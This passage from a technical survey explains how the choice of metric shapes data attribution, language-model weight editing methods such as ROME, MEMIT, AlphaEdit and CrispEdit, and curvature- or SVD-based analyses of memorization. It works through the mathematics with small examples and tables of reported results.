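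The outcome measured also affects whether a test can detect a difference between methods. If the examples' scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, the average effect of the top-scoring fifth is proportional to the correlation between scores and effects. A method with a 10 percent lower correlation, roughly the difference in Kreer and colleagues' test, would then shrink a 15-point gap in misalignment to 13.5 points. Paulo and colleagues judged 440 answers from each of 12 models. If the answers were independent, this sampling alone would give each gap a standard error of about 1 point, so the test could easily miss such a difference. It would probably detect a loss of a quarter, about how far GradSim fell behind K-FAC on grammar.

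Training length remains a plausible part of the explanation. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned for about 370 updates and changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Sindlinger and colleagues trained all the weights from scratch on billions of tokens. Curvature can alter an example's effect over more updates in a long run, so an inverse curvature matrix should help more there.

None of these studies compares the same methods, using the same measure of accuracy, on both kinds of training. A direct test of the idea would add plain and Adam-scaled gradient similarity to the *dattri-LLM* tests, then repeat them with more updates. If the idea is right, the simpler scores should do about as well as EK-FAC after 16 updates and fall behind as training continues.

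## How does the metric decide what a weight edit preserves?

Data attribution uses a metric to estimate what past training did to the weights, while model editing uses one to help choose a new change. Suppose a language model answers "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is, and someone wants it to answer "Paris" while the rest of its behavior stays the same. Many different weight changes would produce the new answer. Editing methods usually look for the smallest one, because a small change should do little damage elsewhere, and the metric determines which change counts as smallest.

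### The smallest change that gives the new answer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network. This matrix is the second of the two in a multilayer perceptron, and it turns a list of activations $z$ into $Wz$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory, in which the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" are a key $k$ and $Wk$ is the value stored for that key.

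ROME computes the key $k$ by averaging those activations over short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent, without changing any weights, to search for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit $\Delta$ must then satisfy $(W+\Delta)k=v$, or $\Delta k=r$ with $r=v-Wk$.

On ordinary text, the edit changes the layer's output by $\Delta z$. The average squared size of this disturbance is

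$$\mathbb E\,\|\Delta z\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top),\qquad C=\mathbb E[zz^\top].$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, without subtracting the mean, and not the coordinate matrix that the letter stood for earlier. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. ROME minimizes the disturbance subject to $\Delta k=r$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\mu$, the condition for a minimum is $2\Delta C=\mu k^\top$, so $\Delta=\tfrac12\mu k^\top C^{-1}$. Multiplying by $k$ and using the constraint gives $\mu$, and hence

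$$\Delta=\frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

With $C=I$, this is the shortest edit in Euclidean length.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and $C=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, so the first input is typically ten times as large as the second. The edit must raise the output for the key $k=(1,1)$ by 1.

| Metric | Edit | Squared Euclidean length | Disturbance on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
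| Euclidean | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.50 | 25.25 |
| Weighted by $C$ | $(0.01,\,0.99)$ | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The $C$-weighted edit acts almost entirely through the second input, which is usually small. Its squared Euclidean length is nearly twice that of the Euclidean edit, but it disturbs ordinary text about 25 times less. It also changes the network in the same way whatever units the inputs are in. If we divide the first input by 10 and rescale its weight to match, $C$ becomes the identity matrix and $k$ becomes $(0.1,1)$. The Euclidean edit in these units is the same as the $C$-weighted edit in the old ones.

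It is easy to make a model produce the new answer. On 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 percent of the time before editing, 99.8 percent after ROME, and 99.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The methods differ mainly in how well the new fact carries over to rephrased questions and in what else they change.

### The same matrix as a penalty and as a projection

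MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, inserts thousands of facts at once and gives up the exact constraint. Put the keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and the required changes in the columns of $R$. For a first batch of edits, MEMIT minimizes

$$\|\Delta K-R\|^2+\lambda\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta=RK^\top(KK^\top+\lambda C)^{-1}.$$

In the example with $\lambda=1$, the edit is $(0.005,\,0.498)$. It has the same direction as ROME's edit and about half the length, so it makes about half the required change and causes about a quarter of the disturbance. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the edit approaches ROME's.

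*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the penalty with a strict constraint by projecting each edit onto the null space of $C$, the input directions that never occur in the preserved text. An edit confined to these directions leaves the layer's output on that text unchanged, however large the edit is. In the example, $C$ has no null space, so no edit would be possible, but in practice the method counts eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. With a threshold of 10, the edit can act only on the second input. If we ignore the method's regularization term, the edit becomes $(0,1)$ with a disturbance of 1, almost the same as ROME's.

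Like the eigenvalue cutoffs in influence scores, this threshold depends on the units of the inputs. If we divide the first input by 10, both eigenvalues of $C$ equal 1, and no threshold can separate the two inputs.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how long the protection lasts. They reproduced the method's success at inserting facts, with Llama 3 (8 billion weights) preferring the new answer in 99.3 percent of cases after 2,000 edits. But its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable until about 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavily edited models also did worse on general tasks and on a test of whether they refuse unsafe requests.

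This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which covers only exact null directions of the text behind $C$. When a threshold determines which directions count as null, each edit can slightly disturb even that text, and these disturbances can add up over thousands of edits. Closely related facts may also produce activations similar to the edited key, so an edit that changes the output for that key tends to change the output for those facts too.

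### Choosing the text means choosing the metric

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moir* that $C$ is the activation matrix of K-FAC, computed on whatever text the editor wants to preserve. K-FAC's metric for a layer is $C\otimes S$, where $S$ is the covariance of the gradients at the layer's outputs. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use only $C$.

For an edit with an exact constraint, leaving out $S$ makes no difference. Under the full K-FAC metric, an edit has squared length $\operatorname{tr}(S\Delta C\Delta^\top)$. Let $\Delta^\star$ be ROME's edit. Any other edit that meets the constraint has the form $\Delta^\star+E$ with $Ek=0$, and its squared length is

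$$\operatorname{tr}(S\Delta^\star C\Delta^{\star\top})+2\operatorname{tr}(S\Delta^\star CE^\top)+\operatorname{tr}(SECE^\top).$$

ROME's formula gives $\Delta^\star C=rk^\top/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$, so the middle term contains $k^\top E^\top=(Ek)^\top$, which is zero. The last term is never negative, so no other edit is shorter than $\Delta^\star$. This holds for any $S$ because the constraint already fixes every component of the output change for the key.

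The result does not extend to MEMIT, whose formula lacks $S$ only because its objective does. If $S$ were added to MEMIT's penalty, it would not cancel, and the edit would make less of the required change along output directions where $S$ is large. The argument also takes the new value $v$ as given, but the output side matters in the separate search that finds $v$.

Ordinary text affects these editors only through $C$, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Suppose that in the two-input layer, mathematical text has the opposite pattern from Wikipedia, with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$. The edit that disturbed Wikipedia by 0.99 disturbs mathematical text by 98, about four times as much as the Euclidean edit. If we compute $C$ from equal parts of both, the best edit is the Euclidean one, which disturbs each by 25.25.

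Kwon and colleagues tested this in real models. They replaced Wikipedia with text that the model generates after a single random token. They reasoned that this text reflects what the model does after all its training, including later instruction tuning, and requires no access to the training data. The table shows results for three chat models after one large batch of edits. Edit success is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the math score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All figures are percentages.

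| Method and model | Edit success, Wikipedia | Edit success, own text | Math before editing | Math, Wikipedia | Math, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits, OLMo-2 7B | 82.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 35.1 | 48.3 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 93.0 | 77.8 | 4.0 | 37.5 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits, Qwen3 8B | 91.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 78.7 | 84.7 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, OLMo-2 7B | 36.0 | 36.4 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
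| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 41.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 47.4 | 88.2 | 2.6 | 75.9 |

With MEMIT, the model's own text protected mathematics better than Wikipedia did in all three models. With AlphaEdit, the model's own text did far better on Qwen3, there was almost no difference on OLMo-2, and Wikipedia did slightly better on Llama 3.1. Kwon and colleagues say the gain comes without a loss in editing quality, but edit success fell in four of the six rows.

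However, fewer successful edits can't explain the gap on Qwen3. With Wikipedia text, roughly 4,000 of 5,000 AlphaEdit edits succeeded (80.9 percent), and the math score afterward was 12.4. With the model's own text, roughly 4,700 of 10,000 edits succeeded, and the score was 75.9.

The text used to compute $C$ doesn't have to come from the model either. Kwon and colleagues also computed $C$ from OLMo-2's public pretraining data, which are 95 percent web pages. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the math score was 48.5 percent, about the same as with the model's own text. The breadth of the text may therefore matter most.

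### Editing where the outputs hardly change

A layer's output can change without affecting the model's predictions, so methods that preserve layer outputs may restrict edits more than necessary. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures disturbance at the network's final outputs. It fine-tunes the model on the desired answers while limiting how much the model's predictions change on a separate sample of text, the capability dataset.

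To limit the edit's effect on that dataset, Ikram and colleagues use the Bregman divergence, as the PBRF does, rather than the rise in loss. If the model has not converged, the rise in loss has a first-order term, and its second-order term includes the residual as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, which removes the first-order term and the residual. For a small weight change $\delta$, only $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ remains, whether or not training has converged.

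For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta=1$, output $\theta^2$ and label 2, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta^2-2)^2$. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 moves the output from 1 to 1.21, which lowers the loss by 0.188. The Bregman divergence is $\tfrac12(0.21)^2=0.022$, close to the 0.020 that the Gauss-Newton value of 4 predicts. The divergence measures the change in output even when that change improves the model, so CrispEdit preserves the model's current behavior, including its mistakes.

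To make this practical, CrispEdit approximates $G$ with K-FAC and ranks the product directions by curvature. At every step of fine-tuning, it removes the gradient's components along the sharpest directions, which together account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total curvature. The output factor $S$ does matter here, because fine-tuning doesn't fix the layer's output in advance.

Suppose $C=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ again, but the layer has two outputs and $S=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.01)$. The table compares AlphaEdit with a threshold of 10 and CrispEdit with $\gamma=0.9$.

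| Weight | K-FAC curvature | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 100 | Blocked | Blocked |
| First input to second output | 1 | Blocked | Free |
| Second input to first output | 1 | Free | Free |
| Second input to second output | 0.01 | Free | Free |

AlphaEdit blocks every weight on the first input, including one that barely affects the predictions. Ikram and colleagues prove a general version of this for the null spaces of a single layer. If an edit leaves the layer's outputs on the preserved text unchanged, it also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so $G$ assigns it zero length. But an edit with zero length under $G$ can still change the layer's outputs. The proof applies only to exact null spaces. With the thresholds that both methods use in practice, either method may block a direction that the other allows.

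In a small experiment comparing the matrices, Ikram and colleagues trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on clothing images while blocking weight changes in the directions that were sharp under each matrix. The Hessian gave the best trade-off between the old task and the new one, with the Gauss-Newton matrix close behind. K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton result, but the covariance of activations did clearly worse.

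They then made 3,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B, using curvature computed on Wikipedia. The models answered freely, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows percentages for one of their three sets of facts.

| Method | Edited facts correct | Rephrased questions correct | Following instructions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
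| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer | 69.5 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit inserted the most facts with no clear loss of ability. Each ability test used only 200 questions, so a score near 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the apparent gain on GSM8K means little. Restricting fine-tuning to one layer preserved abilities as well as CrispEdit did, without any curvature matrix, but using curvature allowed more edits to succeed.

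The threshold $\gamma$ affects both how often edits succeed and how well the model keeps its other abilities. On the facts in the table, raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut edit success from 80.5 to 37.8 percent. On another set, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the GSM8K score from 75.0 to 43.5. The method also did more damage to a smaller model. After 3,000 edits to the version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-following score fell from 48.3 to 32.8 percent, though the GSM8K score did not fall.

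Wikipedia text was enough to protect mathematics in Llama 3 here, but it failed badly with MEMIT in Kwon and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1. Their AlphaEdit results on the same model suggest one reason, which is that the choice of text may matter less when a method blocks directions completely, as long as the blocked directions include the ones that mathematics depends on.

### The optimizer can undo the projection

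CrispEdit projects the gradient and then passes it to Adam, which uses a different metric from the projection. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Adam's rescaling moves the update out of the permitted directions. For example, if the only permitted direction is $(1,\,0.1)$, the projected gradient points along it, but Adam makes the two entries about equal, so its first step is close to $(1,1)$.

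CurvDelta avoids this by applying the projection to the total weight change instead of the gradient, so the edit stays in the permitted space with any optimizer. It also blocks more directions, allowing only those that combine a low-curvature input direction with a low-curvature output direction. In the example with two outputs, only the last of the four weights can change.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on math problems and measured how much general knowledge the models kept. They estimated curvature from 256 samples of web text. Each number is an average accuracy in percent.

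| Method | Gemma 3 1B, math | Gemma 3 1B, knowledge | Llama 2 7B, math | Llama 2 7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 18.1 | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| Fine-tuning mixed with general text | 21.6 | 14.4 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| CrispEdit | 19.0 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 | 22.9 | 34.7 | 41.8 |

Both curvature methods kept more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning. Neither beat the other on both measures, and for Llama 2, mixing general text into the training data beat CurvDelta on both.

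Xiao and colleagues tested the metric more directly by keeping the number of free directions the same and changing only which ones they were. They made a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget facts about some fictional authors while keeping the rest, and confined the change to low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions. The model forgot more with low-curvature directions than with either of the others, and its other abilities stayed intact. With high-curvature or random directions, it lost abilities at the highest learning rate. So the benefit doesn't come merely from restricting the edit, at least in this model and task.

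Xiao and colleagues also derive an upper limit of $\tfrac12\kappa\|\Delta\|^2$ on the disturbance in each layer, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature among the free directions and $\|\Delta\|$ is the Euclidean length of the edit. The limit uses two metrics, K-FAC for the curvature and the identity for the length, and it relies on the K-FAC and small-change approximations. In tests, the KL divergence on the preserved data was larger than the approximation predicted, although the two rose and fell together. The limit is therefore more useful for comparing the safety of different settings than for predicting how much damage an edit will do.

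### Does a successful edit show where a model stores a fact?

Meng and colleagues developed ROME partly to test an idea about storage. They had first looked for the places where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less likely.
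3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. The multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers contributed most of this early effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts, and cited ROME's success in editing one of them as support.

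*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing does not predict where an edit will work. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's average score for producing the new answer was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer except the last, including layers where tracing showed little effect.

For any nonzero key, ROME's formula makes the layer return exactly the requested value, even if $W$ is a random matrix. The model then gives the new answer as long as the layer's output at that token can influence later computation. A successful edit is evidence of that influence, but it doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the same matrix. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which also limits what success at one layer can show.

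Recent practice is consistent with this. Kwon and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B and chose to edit layers 3 to 8. Ikram and colleagues edited layers 19 to 23 of the closely related Llama 3 8B without trying to locate any facts, and succeeded with about 80 percent of the facts they tried to insert.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how a weak editing method can make a location look special. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. A classifier trained on the heads' activations picked out 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple intervention on those heads improved the model's answers more than the same intervention on random heads did, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible intervention for each set. With these interventions, random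 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked as well on their own, and the classifier did not single out any of the five.

They conclude that successful editing provides little or no evidence of location. Their experiment uses one model and tests a broad tendency rather than a single fact. Still, it removes the most natural defense of the earlier inference, that an edit confined to a tiny part of the network could succeed only in the right place.

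The metric is another reason for caution. In ROME's formula, the original weights affect only $r$, the required change in the output. The key and the chosen text determine how the edit spreads over the layer's inputs, through $k^\top C^{-1}$. In the two-input example, the edit falls almost entirely on the second weight when $C$ comes from Wikipedia and almost entirely on the first when it comes from mathematical text. With the Euclidean metric, it falls equally on both. $W$ is the same in all three cases, so the location of the old fact can't explain the difference.

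Some papers explicitly state the metric behind their claims about storage. *AI Engram* (2026) defines a memory trace in the weights as the result of a minimum-norm projection under the Fisher metric. It approximates that metric with K-FAC and assumes that all output directions have equal curvature. Its constraint is soft, so the output factor need not cancel, and a different assumption about output curvature could give a different trace. The definition is precise, but the trace it identifies depends on the metric and on the data used to compute that metric.

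It is easier to show that an edit had few side effects than to show that a layer stored the fact. The first claim needs a stated metric, a stated sample of text and tests of behavior outside that sample. The second also needs evidence that comparable edits to other layers fail, and in these experiments they usually succeeded.

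## Do directions in weight space show how a model stores what it learned?

A successful edit says little about where a model stored the old fact. A more direct approach is to split the existing weights into parts and see whether each part does a recognizable job. The simplest way to do this is singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge0 .$$

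Each term measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by $s_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The top direction, $v_1$, is the unit input that the matrix lengthens most.

Millidge and Black reported in 2022 that the singular directions of weight matrices are often interpretable in language models. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) list that work among several studies that found meaningful structure this way. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate different computations inside a single attention head or multilayer perceptron (MLP). *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats the singular directions of MLP weights as interpretable units that can be found without extra training.

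Braun and colleagues point out that singular vectors describe only one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Another limit is that the definition of $v_1$ uses Euclidean length for both the input and the output.

### Rescaling can swap the top direction

An attention head compares two tokens with activations $x$ and $y$ by computing the score $(W_Qx)^\top(W_Ky)$, up to a constant factor. The table shows three pairs of query and key weights that give the same score for every $x$ and $y$.

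| Version | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_Q^\top W_K$ | Top direction of $W_Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | diag(2, 1) | diag(1, 2) | diag(2, 2) | First |
| Rescaled | diag(0.5, 4) | diag(4, 0.5) | diag(2, 2) | Second |
| Balanced | diag(1.41, 1.41) | diag(1.41, 1.41) | diag(2, 2) | None |

The head responds to both directions equally, but someone who inspects $W_Q$ would conclude that the original head responds mainly to the first direction and the rescaled head to the second.

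The general symmetry, which Zhao and colleagues list for standard attention, replaces $W_Q$ by $BW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $B^{-\top}W_K$ for any invertible matrix $B$. If the rows of $W_Q$ are linearly independent, a suitable $B$ can turn any set of perpendicular directions in their span into the singular vectors, in any order. Only the span stays the same. Many recent models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out most choices of $B$. But rescaling each pair separately is still possible, and is enough to reorder the directions.

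The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ escapes this problem because $B$ cancels:

$$(BW_Q)^\top(B^{-\top}W_K)=W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The top singular vectors of the product of an attention head's query and key matrices are the unit activations $x$ and $y$ that give the highest score. A head's value and output matrices can be multiplied together and analyzed in the same way, but the two layers of an MLP can't, because there is a nonlinearity between them.

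The product still relies on an inner product for activations, since "unit activations" assumes a way to measure their length. If we store the first activation coordinate as ten times its old value and adjust all the weights that read or write it, the product becomes diag(0.02, 2), and the second direction now ranks first. Normalization layers limit such rescaling in many language models, because they divide activations by their Euclidean length, which only rotations and reflections preserve. So the Euclidean inner product has some justification in those models.

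But the function a network computes doesn't by itself determine how the network stores what it learned. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) presents small networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their activations. It also shows that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm makes these patterns unique.

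In the attention example, that rule selects the balanced version, whose squared weights add up to 8, compared with 10 for the original and 32.5 for the rescaled version. More generally, when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have the smallest sum of squared weights for a given product, the input directions of $W_Q$ match those of the product. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks toward this minimum. Kim's eight public models were already close to balanced, although that check covered only each head's overall scale. The way people train networks may therefore make the singular vectors of trained weights less arbitrary than the symmetry allows.

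### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split weights in a way that takes data into account. They wanted to separate the weights a model uses to recite training text from those it uses more generally. They first computed K-FAC's activation matrix $Z$ and gradient matrix $S$ for the MLP layers of a language model, using about 20 million tokens and labels sampled from the model. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $Z$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $S$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The edit then has four steps:

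1. Express the weight matrix in these directions by computing $c_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
2. Rank the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along $u_iv_j^\top$.
3. Starting from the top, keep pairs until their curvature adds up to a chosen share $\rho$ of the total.
4. Set every other $c_{ij}$ to zero and rebuild the matrix.

Earlier work found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging curvature over the data makes memorizing directions flatter than shared ones, so removing the flattest directions still targets memorization. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 examples, each through its own weight direction, with curvature 100 on that example and zero on the rest. Another direction has curvature 1 on every example because they all use it. Averaged over the data, each memorizing direction has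 curvature 0.1, a tenth of the shared direction's.

Merullo and colleagues describe the individual directions as largely canceling in the average. "Diluted" is more accurate, since no example's Fisher curvature can be negative and so none can cancel another's. The model's confidence could also help keep the average curvature low. As in the coin example, Fisher curvature with respect to the log-odds is close to zero when a model is nearly certain. Models often predict memorized text with near certainty, so such text may add little curvature even before averaging. Merullo and colleagues studied averages over many examples, and their results fit both explanations.

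The first experiment measured how strongly activations line up with different parts of the spectrum. At the input to layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text. Singular vectors showed large differences in a few places, but those differences followed no consistent order from top to bottom.

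### How much less did the models recite?

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit by giving the models the openings of memorized passages and checking whether the models continued them word for word. One set of passages came from the training data, and the other contained famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edits.

They compared K-FAC with two alternatives. One removes the smallest singular values of a weight matrix. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses text to forget and text to keep when training a mask that switches off individual weights. The table shows the share of quotations that each model recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

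| Method | Quotations recited, 7B (%) | Perplexity, 7B | Quotations recited, 1B (%) | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9 | 19.0 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| K-FAC | 16.1 | 22.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Singular vectors | 17.5 | 22.5 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Trained mask | 60.0 | 23.6 | 57.0 | 25.4 |

All three methods cut exact recitation of held-out training passages to 6 percent or less. The trained mask carried over poorly to the quotations, probably because it had learned to suppress the kind of passage in its training set. On the 7B model, K-FAC and singular vectors were almost tied, with a gap of 1.4 points, or about seven of the 512 quotations. K-FAC had a clearer lead on the 1B model, and also on the 7B model when near-verbatim recitation was included, at 23.8 percent against 30.4 percent for singular vectors.

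These figures compare tuned edits, so they don't isolate the effect of the basis. On the 7B model, the K-FAC edit changed layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60 percent of the curvature in two of each layer's three MLP matrices. The singular-vector edit changed only layer 21, mainly in one matrix. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by checking which edits reduced memorization, so they needed labels for memorized text to find the best place for the K-FAC edit, even though the edit itself doesn't use them.

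*Small Singular Values Matter* suggests a reason for the close result. It compared the singular vectors of transformer weights with the eigenvectors of activation covariance, and found considerable overlap wherever the singular values differed from those of a random matrix. If the two sets of vectors overlap, edits based on them may remove similar parts of the weights. But some of the smallest singular values also differed from those of a random matrix, so discarding small singular values can remove learned structure as well as noise.

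The comparison is fairer in an experiment on images, where both methods edited the same two layers. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the images had random labels, which it could fit only by memorization.

| Method | Random labels reproduced (%) | True labels recovered (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
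| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Singular vectors | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |

Both edits removed the same amount of memorization, but the K-FAC edit left a better classifier. This is the strongest evidence in the study that curvature helps choose what to remove. The separation between memorized and clean images in the curvature basis was sharper in classifiers trained with more weight decay. Weight decay penalizes the Euclidean size of the weights, so the separation may partly depend on the coordinates used in training.

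### Arithmetic, facts and logic

Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the K-FAC edit had changed. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 7B model.

| Task | Before editing | K-FAC | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, math word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
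| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions, with a relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

The edit hurt arithmetic and recall of facts most, while performance on logic and on questions that came with a source text held up well. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. With about 250 questions per task, the gains on logic are too small to mean much, but the losses on arithmetic are large and appear in several tests.

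Merullo and colleagues interpret this as a spectrum from memorization to reasoning. They suggest that arithmetic and fact recall depend on specialized weight directions that few inputs use. Rare facts fit this account. Accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on more common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. They acknowledge that a rarely used direction might contain a precise and sophisticated method of calculation, so flatness alone doesn't show that the model memorized its arithmetic.

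The text used to measure curvature could produce the same pattern. If arithmetic is rare in the sample, a direction that matters only for arithmetic has low average curvature, regardless of how the model computes it. Computing $Z$ and $S$ from mathematical text would test this. If the edit then left arithmetic intact, arithmetic's place on the spectrum would partly reflect the choice of text, as the side effects of factual edits do.

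The study reports these task results only for K-FAC and the trained mask, even in its appendices. The mask did much less harm to GSM8K performance, so suppressing recitation doesn't always cause losses this large. But without results for singular vectors, we can't tell whether the spectrum is specific to the curvature basis or would appear after other large cuts to the same layers.

### Which conclusions survive a change of basis?

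The drop in recitation was measured on the edited model's outputs, so it holds in any coordinates. But the method for choosing the edit depends on the coordinates, because ranking eigenvectors by curvature requires a second metric, here the Euclidean one.

In an MLP like OLMo-2's, for example, the up projection matrix produces values that the network multiplies by a gate and passes to another matrix. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights in the up projection by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the function stays the same.

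Suppose the up projection has one input, with an average square of 1, and two units, each with an incoming weight of 1. The average squared gradients at the units are 4 and 1. With $\rho=0.6$, the edit keeps the first unit's weight, which has 80 percent of the curvature, and deletes the second's. Rescaling the first unit by 4 divides its gradient by 4, so its average squared gradient falls to 0.25. The second unit's weight then has 80 percent of the curvature, so the edit keeps it and deletes the first unit's. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function before the edit but different functions after it.

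Ranking by $c_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$ would avoid the problem in this example. This product estimates how much damage removing a component does, and for the first unit it is 4 both before and after rescaling. In general, rescaling can also change the eigenvectors, so this ranking isn't a complete solution. Repeating the published edit on randomly rescaled copies of OLMo-2 would show how much the issue matters in practice.

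Part of the argument about memorization can also avoid the Euclidean metric. Whether a memorizing direction is flatter than a shared one depends on the units, because the comparison is between two different directions. But changing the units doesn't affect the fraction of the curvature along one direction that comes from a single example, because it multiplies that example's curvature and the total over all examples by the same factor. In the case with 1,000 memorized passages, this fraction is 1 for a memorizing direction and 0.001 for the shared one. One could search for directions with a high ratio of curvature on memorized text to curvature on ordinary text, which would require no other metric as long as the curvature matrix for ordinary text had an inverse.

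### Learning the parts from the model's behavior

Singular vectors and K-FAC both get their directions from a formula. Parameter decomposition instead trains a set of components, subject to requirements on how the network uses them. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes all the network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each of which can span several layers. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

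APD has a loss for each requirement:

- The squared difference between $\theta$ and the sum of the components.
- The change in the network's output when it runs with only the components that seem most important for the current input.
- The sum of the singular values of each active component's matrices, raised to a power $p$ below 1. This is a smooth substitute for rank, the number of nonzero singular values.

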